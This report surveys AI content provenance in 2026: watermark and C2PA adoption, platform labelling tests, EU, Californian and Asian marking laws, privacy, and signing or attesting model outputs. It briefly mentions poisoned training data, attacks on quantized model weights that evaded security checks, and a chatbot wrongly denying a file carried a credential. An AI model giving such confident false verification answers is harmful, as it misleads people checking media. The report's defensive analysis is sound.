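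Platforms may soon show both AI labels and camera credentials in the same feed. People who have learned to look for AI labels could then assume an unmarked video is real, while those who have learned to look for credentials could find it suspicious. Researchers could measure this by showing people genuine footage with and without credentials in feeds where credentials are rare, common or almost universal. Until they do, platforms that tell viewers a video's provenance is unknown should also explain that many genuine recordings have no credential.

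## How much media is marked, and do platforms show the marks?

People can respond to a provenance mark only if they see it. A camera or AI generator has to make the mark, editing software has to keep it, and a platform or browser has to show it. C2PA's standard is voluntary, so a company can join the coalition without doing any of this. In October 2025, Google, Meta and Microsoft sat on the coalition's steering committee and TikTok was a general member. But The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) found that none of the eight platforms it tested fully supported the standard.

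### Cameras, phones and newsrooms

Provenance marking is further along in professional cameras than in the rest of the media chain. Nikon, Leica and Sony sell cameras that can sign photographs, and in 2025 Sony released the first camcorder to sign video. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺, 2026) reports from a broadcasters' meeting in Tokyo that a growing share of the photographs reaching broadcasters carry credentials.

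Many of those credentials cannot reach viewers. Adobe Premiere supports them, but according to 小寺 the specialised programs for editing television news do not. A station's archive software, video servers and encoders would need to support them too, and Japanese broadcasters cannot yet transmit them in the signal. 小寺 advises stations to measure how many credentials survive their own workflow.

Google's Pixel 10 signs its photographs under C2PA, while Apple has built a separate system. Apple (2026) says that iPhone 18 Pro owners must select a Reference mode before taking a picture, and that its servers then develop the signed sensor data into a reference image that nobody can alter. The Photos app shows this image beside the ordinary photograph so that viewers can compare them by eye. The announcement does not mention C2PA. At launch, owners could not capture reference images in the European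 Union or China.

Having to choose a special mode will probably keep the number of marked photos low. According to Gen-ai.news's summary of PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026), photographers tend not to use authentication tools that require extra steps.

### An audit of 50 image generators

The most detailed count of marks on AI pictures, *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), is now more than a year old. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two pictures with each, including one of a PhD student and one obvious deepfake, such as Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files, the documentation and any public code for marks.

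| Type of generator | Tested | With a machine-readable mark | With a visible mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies running their own models | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Services connected to another company's model | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Apps that use other developers' models under their own name | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

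The 38% is generous, because five of the 19 generators marked only some of their pictures. Another six relied on metadata alone. Only five of the 50 used C2PA. (Nemecek and colleagues cite the audit as finding that 18% of generators use C2PA-style labels, but 18% is the share with visible marks.)

Most of the unmarked generators were small services built on other companies' models. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that a model developer's watermark often did not carry over to the services that used its model. Those small services then had to add their own marks, and most did not.

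The share of AI pictures with a mark may differ greatly from the share of generators that add one. ChatGPT and Gemini, which both added marks, probably make far more pictures than an obscure phone app. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* says that over 20 billion items have been marked with SynthID since 2023. The auditors may also have missed watermarks that companies kept secret.

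### Where the large companies stand

Since that audit, several large companies have added a second kind of mark or opened a public checker:

| Company | Marks on its AI images | Public checker |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID and Content Credentials; visible mark optional since August 2026 | In Gemini, Chrome and Search |
| OpenAI | SynthID and Content Credentials; visible mark on request | A website for images and audio |
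| Meta | Its own watermark, Content Seal | A website, in preview |
| Apple | SynthID planned for later in 2026, on most edited images | None announced for AI marks |

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to images in 2024. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* announced that the company's image generator had passed C2PA's conformance programme and would also add SynthID. The company extended SynthID to audio in July and announced in October that it would extend its provenance work to text in the EU. Coverage still has gaps. It varies by product, model, file type and export method, according to OpenAI's help page. The public checker does not accept video, although OpenAI's Sora made some of the most convincing fake videos of 2025.

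Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee but has relied mainly on other marks. In March 2026 the online publication Indicator found that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to pictures from its AI website. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* calls this a failure by a committee member. That summer Meta released an image generator called Muse Image, whose pictures carry the Content Seal watermark, and a public tool to detect the watermark. According to the Reuters report on GDN Online, the tool recognised all 40 Muse Image pictures in a test but missed 55% of them after reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta said that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

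Smaller developers lag behind larger ones. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies whose AI tools make pictures, video or sound. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of the 13 seemed to have none. Of the six detectors they found, only one recognised every test image from its own company's generator. A miss may mean that the generator didn't add the mark or that the detector failed to find it, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

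### Models that people run themselves

An AI company can guarantee that its model's output is marked only while it controls the software that adds the mark. With ChatGPT or Gemini, the model and the watermarking program both run on the company's machines, so the user receives a picture that is already marked. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can run the model on their own computer. Watermarking is then usually a separate step in a program the user controls.

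Nemecek and colleagues disabled the watermark that comes with Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight model from Stability AI, because they wanted their test pictures to carry only the watermark they were studying. Some developers also leave the watermark out of their products. Rijsbosch and colleagues found a watermarking library in the public code of both Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, the main suppliers of open image models in their sample. They detected the library's mark in six other companies' generators but found none in many others built on the same models. None of the five open models they ran through Hugging Face's web interface produced a marked picture.

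Rijsbosch and colleagues want developers to build the watermark into the model itself, so that its output is marked unless someone works to remove the watermark. This would help with careless services, which could no longer lose the mark by skipping a step. It would do less to stop a determined person, who can modify the weights, and it would not affect the unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

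Such models are also getting easier to run. Gen-ai.news reported in October 2026 that Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Image Klein needs a graphics card with only 8 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have. People could therefore make unmarked AI pictures at home even if every large company marked everything.

### What happens after an upload

The Washington Post tested whether platforms show the marks by posting one video on eight of them with the default settings. Its reporters had made the video with Sora and confirmed that it carried a Content Credential naming OpenAI. Every platform removed the credential. Only YouTube displayed a notice, which viewers had to click to open the description to see. The notice said "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

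Not all of the eight had promised to do better. TikTok and LinkedIn had said that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and Snapchat had no apparent connection with C2PA. One clip also can't show how often a platform labels AI content. Indicator's two larger tests give a better idea:

| Test | What Indicator posted | Share labelled as AI |
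|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 posts (33%); Pinterest did best with 55% |
| March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos on the same platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 (14%) |

Every platform except Instagram improved between the two tests. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains many of the remaining failures. The AI companies recorded the same fact, that a model had made the picture, in different places. OpenAI and Google put it in a C2PA manifest, but used different versions of the standard. Meta put it in the ordinary photo metadata that IPTC maintains. Each platform looked in only some of these places:

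| Platform | OpenAI's mark | Google's mark | Meta's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Recognised | Recognised | Missed |
| Pinterest | Recognised | Missed | Recognised |
| Instagram | Apparently not checked | Apparently not checked | Recognised on some images |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised marks from two of the three companies, which would account for their identical scores of 67% if Indicator used the three companies' tools about equally. Each platform could have reached 100% just by reading the third company's metadata too. IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both signed manifests and ordinary metadata. This is easy to do and would help immediately, but it would also let platforms delay supporting signed manifests, which are harder to fake.

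Indicator's tests used fresh files from three companies that cooperate on marking, so the tests were easier than what platforms face every day. The non-profit AI Forensics examined posts that appeared in search results in 2025. About half of the TikTok posts with AI imagery had a label. On Instagram 23% did, but the sample was only 13 posts. Some of the TikTok disclosures were hard to see because users had put them in long lists of hashtags.

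TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos through its detection systems, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*. Without the number of AI videos the systems missed, this doesn't show how well they work. In 2026, YouTube made its labels more prominent and began to label some realistic AI videos whose makers had not disclosed the use of AI, according to *AI Labels Everywhere*, a guide for marketers (Satish M, 2026). Both changes address faults that the 2025 tests found, but Indicator has not run an upload test since YouTube made them.

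A platform that shows no label may still have read the mark. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the data and sometimes use it only internally. Internal use doesn't help viewers or anyone who downloads the file after the platform has stripped the data.

### Checking a file by hand

Viewers who see no label can check for a hidden mark, but they need the right company's tool. EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, reviewed the checkers available in summer 2026. Those from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok's owner ByteDance were each meant for content from the company's own tools. A journalist with a picture of unknown origin would have to try all four, and four negative results would not rule out other generators, including all the open models.

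The checkers have practical limits too. EBU staff photographed a Google AI image on a screen, and Google's checker did not find the mark in the photograph. OpenAI's checker can't recognise pictures made before the company began marking them. It also doesn't support video, so some journalists submit screenshots instead.

Many people ask a chatbot whether media is AI-generated. In a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of videos made with OpenAI's own Sora. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* adds that ChatGPT also denied that a video had a Content Credential when it did. A chatbot does much better if its maker has connected it to a watermark detector. Gemini recognised all five Google AI images that NewsGuard showed it, even though NewsGuard had removed their visible marks. These tests date from early 2026 and the chatbots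 have changed since, but a confident answer is still unreliable unless the chatbot has run a check.

### Visible marks

Viewers can see a visible mark without a tool or the platform's cooperation. Google used to put one on every picture from its Gemini app, in addition to the invisible SynthID watermark. On 14 August 2026 it announced that users could turn visible marks off for images, videos and songs. Thurrott's *Google Gemini users can now hide watermarks on their AI generated media* (2026) quotes an exception for countries where the law requires visible marks. SynthID and the C2PA metadata stay in the file. Android Authority (2026) reports that removing the visible mark had been among the ten most popular requests from Gemini users.

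Google gave up only limited protection, because anyone could already crop the mark or paint over it. But most people left it in place, so viewers could see that the pictures came from Gemini. Viewers of a Gemini picture without the visible mark now depend on the platform to label it, and in March Pinterest failed to recognise Google's metadata.

Other companies had already made visible marks optional. OpenAI adds one to an image if the user asks for it in the prompt. Adobe lets its business customers choose, but its *Generative AI content transparency* (2026) says they cannot switch off the C2PA metadata. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, five of the nine generators with visible marks let users remove them. Some of the five required a paid subscription for this, so their marks were partly a way to sell subscriptions.

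### Advertisements

Few advertisers seem to disclose their use of AI, even though they know how they made their pictures and platforms have to guess. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study of Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software, flagged one file in 11 as containing AI media, and only two of those 3,379 files disclosed it. Some flags were probably wrong, but the disclosure rate would still be below 1% unless nearly all of them were.

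Meta says it now labels AI advertisements itself. According to Compare the Cloud, since June 2026 its systems have scanned every advertisement and labelled images and video made with AI, and advertisers can't opt out. A label Meta displays beside an advertisement is not part of the advertiser's file, so both reports may be right. Nobody outside Meta has published how many AI advertisements its scanner misses.

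Political campaigns disclosed AI more often than these brands, but still in a minority of cases. Nieman Lab, citing Poynter, reported that campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 American midterm elections. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. Fortune reported that more than 70% of them had no AI disclosure. The true undisclosed share is probably higher, because researchers can more easily identify AI videos that have a disclosure.

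The videos ranged from substitutes for stock footage to an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Voters need a warning much more for videos like the monologue, but the campaigns that make them also have the most to lose by disclosing them.

### Why each link waits for the others

Suppose that generators mark a share m of AI pictures, that a share k of those marks survives editing and upload, and that platforms show a share s of the surviving marks. Viewers then see a mark on

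m × k × s

of all AI pictures. If each share is one half, viewers see a mark on one picture in eight. A generator that starts marking everything raises this only to one in four for its own pictures, and if platforms show nothing, its work makes no difference to viewers. A platform that builds an excellent display gets equally little from it while most files arrive unmarked. Each company can therefore say, with some justice, that its own effort will pay off only after the others have acted.

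The companies that pay for marking also get only part of the benefit. Readers, newsrooms and people whose faces appear in deepfakes gain the most, but they don't pay the generator companies or platforms for it. A company whose generator adds visible marks may lose customers to one whose generator doesn't. Platforms have to run the checks and handle complaints about wrong labels, and the labels may make people less willing to share some posts.

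Large companies have some reasons of their own to add hidden marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that the marks help these companies keep AI output out of their training data and off their platforms, and protect intellectual property. This fits the researchers' audit, in which the companies with machine-readable marks were mostly large and many also ran a platform or search engine. Hidden marks serve these purposes even if viewers never see them, which may be why companies have adopted them faster than labels.

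Platforms have a stronger motive to police copyright than to label media, because a film studio can sue a platform that ignores its claims, while a viewer misled by an unlabelled video usually can't. Fast Company Middle East points out that platforms have spent two decades learning to detect copyright violations and already process content on a huge scale.

Some companies own several links in the chain, so waiting for others can't explain every failure. Google makes phones, AI generators and a browser, and runs YouTube, while Meta makes AI generators and runs Instagram. In October 2025 Indicator found that both regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and that TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Hany Farid, a forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

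Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that advises the industry, acknowledged that there might be real technical obstacles, but asked companies to describe them so that others could help. By March, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube were labelling every OpenAI picture and video in Indicator's test, so platforms could overcome the obstacles for files whose marks they had chosen to read.

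## What do laws now require, and can it be done?

Since 2 August 2026, the law has required companies that offer AI generators in the European Union or California to mark their generators' output. China, India and South Korea introduced their own rules a little earlier. Several of these laws call for durable marks, but no known mark resists every attempt to remove it. What companies must do in practice therefore depends largely on how authorities interpret qualifications such as "technically feasible".

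### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, who offer an AI system under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect where the content came from. The maker of a small app built on another company's model is also a provider, so the law covers the services that most often left marks off in the 2025 audit of image generators. The article exempts systems that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user put in.

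Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered pictures, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An AI-written news article that an editor has checked may therefore carry a hidden watermark but no label. Satire and art need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. People who use AI privately are not deployers, so someone who posts a deepfake as a joke has no duty under Article 50.

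The Act requires providers' marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only to the extent that this is "technically feasible". What is feasible depends on the kind of content, what marking costs and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A provider does not break the law just because a skilled attacker erases its watermark. But a mark that was good enough in 2026 may not be once better ones are available.

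The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), an amendment to the Act, gave generators that were on the market before 2 August four more months to comply, until 2 December 2026. The law firm Cobalt (2026) explains that content in circulation before August does not need a mark, although the European Commission recommends adding one where feasible.

The European Commission has also written guidelines on how to interpret Article 50. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, they apply only after formal adoption in every EU language. Companies therefore probably had to start complying before the guidelines applied.

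Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. The AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings before fining it, and may accept a binding promise to fix the problem instead of imposing a fine. If the company ignores an order, EU law allows further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

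### What the Code of Practice asks for

Article 50 does not name any marking technique. Six independent experts appointed by the AI Office specified the details in June 2026. In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) ask providers to mark most content with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and texts of fewer than 200 tokens need no mark. Fingerprints and logs of past output may supplement these marks but not replace them. A provider may use a different technique, or only one, if it can prove the result is at least as good.

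The Code does not mention C2PA, but IPTC (2026) considers it the only technology that meets the criteria for signed metadata. C2PA may not fully meet them, however, because the Code calls for metadata that is signed and time-stamped in a "tamper-evident" way, and the Maryland researchers replaced a C2PA time-stamp without triggering any warning. If European regulators took the wording literally, they would have a reason to press C2PA to fix this.

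Each provider must also offer a free detector for every kind of mark it uses. The detector must be open to the public if the public may see the content, but a provider may restrict a detector for text to verified experts until the technology becomes more reliable. Several other rules address problems that journalists have met with existing checkers:

- The detector must report, where feasible, whether it found metadata, a watermark or something else.
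- Users can request a signed copy of the result, with a hash of the file and the time of the check, so they can later prove what the detector reported.
- A provider that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still reads old marks. If it closes down, it must give the detector to the authorities.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. They can build a shared detector, agree on a standard way to query one another's detectors, or add a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that shows which detector to use. Any of these would spare a journalist from trying every company's detector in turn. But a signpost could be removed or forged, so a detector that finds none would still have to query the others.

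Bontcheva and colleagues list the changes that marks should survive, including compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, repeated translation and being filmed from a screen. Providers must also assess attempts to remove marks or copy them onto other content. But the Code sets no maximum error rate and no minimum share of marks that must survive. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can use their own. They must show the documentation to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it.

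### Who has signed

As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. The deployers include Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania.

Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI were not on the list. Their absence doesn't mean they refused to sign, and Article 50 applies to their European services either way.

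The legal benefit of signing the Code is less clear than the European Commission suggests. The Commission describes the Code as a "legally certain pathway" to compliance, but the amended Act states that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity, and the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The practical benefit is probably in how regulators will enforce the Act. On its web page about the Code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the Commission promises that enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments.

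### California's three dates

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in October 2025, covers more of the path from a generator or camera to the viewer:

| From | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users | Add a hidden mark, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detector |
| 1 January 2027 | Online platforms with more than two million monthly users | Detect standard provenance data, show it to users, and not knowingly strip it |
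| 1 January 2027 | Websites that offer AI models for download | Not knowingly offer a generator that does not add the required marks |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Mark recordings by default, with an option for the user to turn this off |

The law covers pictures, video and sound but not text. The hidden mark must convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. A provider that licenses its model to another company must require that company to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the function is gone. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so one continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million a year. A large company could easily afford that.

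California's platform rules matter most, because Article 50 does not require platforms to keep or show marks. The largest platforms do have a separate European duty to reduce risks, which can include labelling deepfakes. In The Washington Post's test, all eight platforms removed the Content Credential. From January, large platforms that do this knowingly may break Californian law. That law covers only provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, so a platform would probably have to read C2PA manifests but not a proprietary watermark such as SynthID.

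### China, India and South Korea

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on AI content that might mislead the public and hidden labels in file metadata. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and label content as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected. Users must declare AI content they post. A provider may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility, but it must then keep a record for at least six months.

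India's amended rules for online services took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that let people make realistic synthetic pictures, video or sound must label the results prominently. They must also embed "permanent metadata" or another provenance mechanism with a unique identifier, to the extent technically feasible. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. The government dropped an earlier proposal that labels cover at least 10% of a picture.

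South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and is the mildest of the three. AI companies must tell users that they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. Realistic fakes must carry a clear notice. For other output, a machine-readable mark is enough if the company also tells the user at least once that AI made it. Fines go up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

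Of these three countries, China has the most direct ban on tampering with marks. Its rules forbid maliciously removing, altering or forging labels, as well as tools for doing so. Nine months after the rules took effect, a reporter for the *Southern Metropolis Daily* could still buy such tools cheaply.

### Can the requirements be met?

The requirements differ greatly in difficulty:

| Requirement | Evidence | Can companies meet it? |
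|---|---|---|
| Mark images made on the provider's own computers | Google and OpenAI already add both metadata and a watermark | Yes |
| Survive cropping and compression | In Google's tests, SynthID-O's detector found more than 99% of marks | Yes, for pictures |
| Survive being filmed from a screen | Google's checker missed a Google AI image that EBU staff had photographed on a screen | Not reliably |
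| Survive paraphrasing | Young and colleagues consider every text watermark vulnerable to it | No |
| Embed permanent metadata | A screenshot removes it | No |
| Mark output from open models on a user's own computer | The user can turn off or remove the marking step | Only if the user cooperates |

California's law is the strictest. The hidden mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible", and so must the visible mark that users can choose to add. Visible marks and signed metadata fall far short of this standard. A good watermark is extraordinarily difficult to remove by accident, but some deliberate attacks succeed on most pictures.

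The last words of the Californian phrase can be read in two ways. A company might argue that no mark is permanent, so metadata alone is all the law can require. A regulator could reply that durable watermarks already exist, so a company that uses only metadata has not done what is feasible. The second reading seems better, because the first would leave the phrase with almost no effect. The second reading would also bring Californian practice close to the two layers in the European Code. Neither reading makes the mark permanent. Legislators could have avoided implying that it would be by requiring a mark that survives specified alterations at a specified rate.

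A durable watermark also has little room for the details that California requires. SynthID-O holds 136 bits, but after the harshest combined alterations in Google's tests its decoder read only 89% of them correctly. If the errors are independent, the longest message that could get through reliably is about

136 × (1 + 0.11 log₂ 0.11 + 0.89 log₂ 0.89) ≈ 68 bits

This is too short to spell out a company, a version, a time and an identifier, but it can hold an identifier that links to an online record of the rest, which the law allows. The requirement can therefore be met, but only as long as somebody maintains the record.

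Text is harder to mark reliably. Bontcheva and colleagues chose the 200-token minimum because current methods reach "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length. For the published version of Google's text watermark, with 30 rounds and a false positive rate of 1%, reliability depends on the subject. If the writing leaves enough choice of words for an average score of 0.52, the detector would find the mark in about 78% of 200-token passages. In more factual writing with an average of 0.51, it would find only about 22%. The Code accepts lower reliability for such passages. This is realistic, but it means a detector can comply while missing most short factual texts, so the rule offers little to a teacher or an editor.

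Open models are a problem for all of these laws. The Code encourages developers to build watermarks into the model. For open-source systems, it also lets them simply advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata. California's rule for download sites is stricter and could stop careless developers from publishing generators with no marking. But a site's operator may not know that somebody has altered a model to leave out the mark.

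### Are imperfect marks worth requiring?

In the Code's recitals, European regulators state that in most cases no single marking technique is good enough, and that only a combination can meet the Act's requirements, as far as that is feasible. The Code's section on labels adds that disclosure informs people about a file's artificial origin, not about whether its content is trustworthy. On this view, a mark is useful if it identifies AI content from the many people who never try to hide it, and waiting for a perfect mark would leave even that content unmarked.

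The law has already changed what companies do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, reports that Anthropic marks output for users everywhere, not just in Europe. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on transparency tools. If more companies share a watermark, fewer detectors will be needed. Regulators can raise the standard later, because the AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years.

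Critics worry that companies will satisfy the rules without producing evidence people can rely on. A provider can comply by adding both marks, publishing a detector and passing tests it designed itself, even if platforms then remove the metadata and nobody checks the watermark. In comments on the second draft of the Code, WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger rules on public reporting, open-weight models and the integrity of the provenance chain. The final text still has no general duty to publish test results, and only encourages platforms to preserve metadata.

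The regulators are right that imperfect marks are better than none, provided people know how imperfect they are. So the lack of published error rates is a more serious fault than the lack of a perfect watermark. A fact-checker can make good use of a detector that misses a third of marked pictures, but only if the company discloses the miss rate. Publishing these figures would take little extra work, since signatories already have to measure them, and it would show the AI Office which companies are falling behind what is feasible.

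### Privacy and anonymity

A record of where a file came from can reveal who made it. Photographers working in hostile places have told researchers that they choose cameras without C2PA for this reason. If the metadata shows the place, time or device, it could also lead the authorities to a source who passed a recording to a journalist.

WITNESS objected that the draft Code covered privacy in its measures on watermarks and fingerprinting, but not in its measure on signed metadata, which most companies would use. It said the EU's general data protection law was not enough, because experts disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata, so companies would handle it differently. The final Code partly addresses this objection. It encourages companies to add details such as the AI system's name, but without privacy-sensitive information. If personal data is strictly necessary or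 the user asks to include it, the Code recommends storing it separately from the AI label. That separation is voluntary, so companies may still handle personal data differently.

C2PA does not require users to give a name or location, and its redaction rules protect a careful user fairly well. But readers can still see that something was redacted, and a manifest store may still hold the deleted details. If a camera signs every photograph with the same certificate, its pictures can also be linked to each other, though the Pixel 10 does not do this. A photographer who publishes one of these linked pictures under her own name could be identified as the source of the others.

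Removing the whole credential is the safest choice for someone in danger, but it conflicts with rules against removing marks. Under the Code, signatories' terms of use should prohibit intentional removal of metadata, with exceptions for legitimate purposes "such as" security audits and research. Suppose a journalist uses an AI tool to blur a source's face and then deletes the file's metadata to hide when she edited it. Her purpose is surely legitimate, but it is not one of the Code's examples. The Code's measure on fingerprinting and logging does mention the protection of journalistic sources, and adding the same words to the measure on removal would make clear that the exception covers her. Chinese law bans only "malicious" removal, and the authorities decide which removals are malicious.

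California more clearly separates system provenance data, such as the type of device, from personal provenance data, which could be linked to a particular user. Platforms must show and preserve system provenance data, and a provider's detector must not reveal personal provenance data. Camera owners will be able to turn marking off. However, a provider that records which account received each unique identifier on AI content could trace a picture to the person who made it. The law neither requires nor prevents such records.

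Checking a file can also expose people, since an investigator may have to upload a confidential picture to the company that made the generator. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore require detectors to delete the content immediately after the check and use it for almost nothing else. They encourage designs in which the user sends only a derivative that does not reveal what the picture shows. They also want detectors to work on pictures with blurred faces, so that a journalist can check a picture without showing the company who is in it.

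## Can provenance establish which AI produced an output?

A Content Credential or a watermark can link a file or text to an AI company's software. People who rely on an AI's answers often need to know more, such as whether the company used the model they paid for. The same question applies to AI agents, which write code, change files and send messages.

Suppose a town council pays an AI company for access to a large model and asks it for a report on flood defences. The report puts the cost of a new wall at €4 million. The council might want evidence for four claims:

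1. The AI company sent this report.
2. The model that the council paid for wrote it.
3. It answers the council's request, using the documents the council supplied.
4. The wall will cost about €4 million.

Provenance can support the first three claims but not the fourth, because the advertised model can run as promised and still misread a survey. An engineer can check the estimate without knowing who or what wrote it, just as a programmer can test code of unknown origin.

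### Signed answers

A secure web connection already assures the council that it is talking to the AI company's server. But it leaves no evidence to show an auditor later, since the council could have typed the transcript itself. A signature on each answer would solve this. If M is the name of the model, x the request, y the answer and r a random number that the council chose, the company computes

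s = Sign(company's key, H(M, x, y, r))

Anyone who has these four items can verify that the company named M as the source of y in reply to x. The random number prevents the company from passing off an old answer as a new one. Signing requires almost no computation.

Sharif proposes signing every output together with details of the model that produced it. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone may submit to the internet's main standards body. Sharif states that no production system yet ties each output to a model version and its training data in this way.

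Such a signature would be strong evidence for the first claim, but it would support the second only as far as the council trusts the company. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Still, a company that signs a false model name creates lasting evidence against itself, which an employee or auditor might later expose.

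### What C2PA supports for text and documents

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification lets software embed a manifest in a PDF, hide one in plain text as invisible characters, or store one separately from the file. Anthropic attaches signed metadata to files that new Claude models generate, where the product supports it, including files made through its API and coding tool. Ordinary text from Claude carries a watermark but no signed metadata.

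A manifest in a PDF can name the model, but the name is only the signer's statement. The hard binding connects the manifest to the bytes of the PDF, not to the request that led to it. To support a claim about which request led to the PDF, the signer would have to add an assertion containing the request or its hash.

Copying a paragraph out of a PDF leaves the manifest behind, because the manifest is stored in the file, not in the text. A manifest can also be hidden in plain text, but it validates only with the whole text, so it cannot authenticate a copied paragraph.

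### Signed model files

If the council ran an open model on its own computers, it could at least check that it had the right files. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced software for this from a project supported by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The software signs and verifies models of any format or size. According to OpenSSF, signing matters because the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it. The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, a service that links signatures to identities and records them publicly.

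Hashing the files takes most of the time needed to sign a model. A model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 800 gigabytes, and a computer that hashes two gigabytes a second would take about seven minutes to process it. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, says NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes signing as a step towards tamper-proof records about models.

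As with a signed photograph, the user has to trust the signer and the security of the signer's key. *Position*, a paper on the supply chain of machine-learning models, lists malicious replacement of a model and poisoned training data among the dangers. A signature would expose the replacement, but not poisoned data that the developer had used in training.

Signatures also stop applying when somebody quantizes a model, which means storing its weights as less precise numbers to save memory. Quantization changes the files, so the smaller version needs its own signature. Sharif cites research in which attacks on the weights of quantized models succeeded 88.7% of the time and passed all standard security checks.

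When a council uses a hosted service, model signing doesn't show whether the signed model produced the output, which is what matters most to the council. The company may own a correctly signed model and still answer the council's request with a cheaper one.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can connect the signed files to a running server. When the server starts, its chips hash the software they load and sign the hash with a key from the manufacturer. The council's software compares this hash with that of a published version. If the attested software also loads only the signed model and signs each answer with a key that never leaves the protected memory, the council gets evidence for the first three claims without relying on the company's word.

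NVIDIA says that attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and does not slow individual requests. The encryption that protects the running model does delay each piece of work sent to the graphics processor, and it slows data transfer. Sending larger pieces of work reduces the effect.

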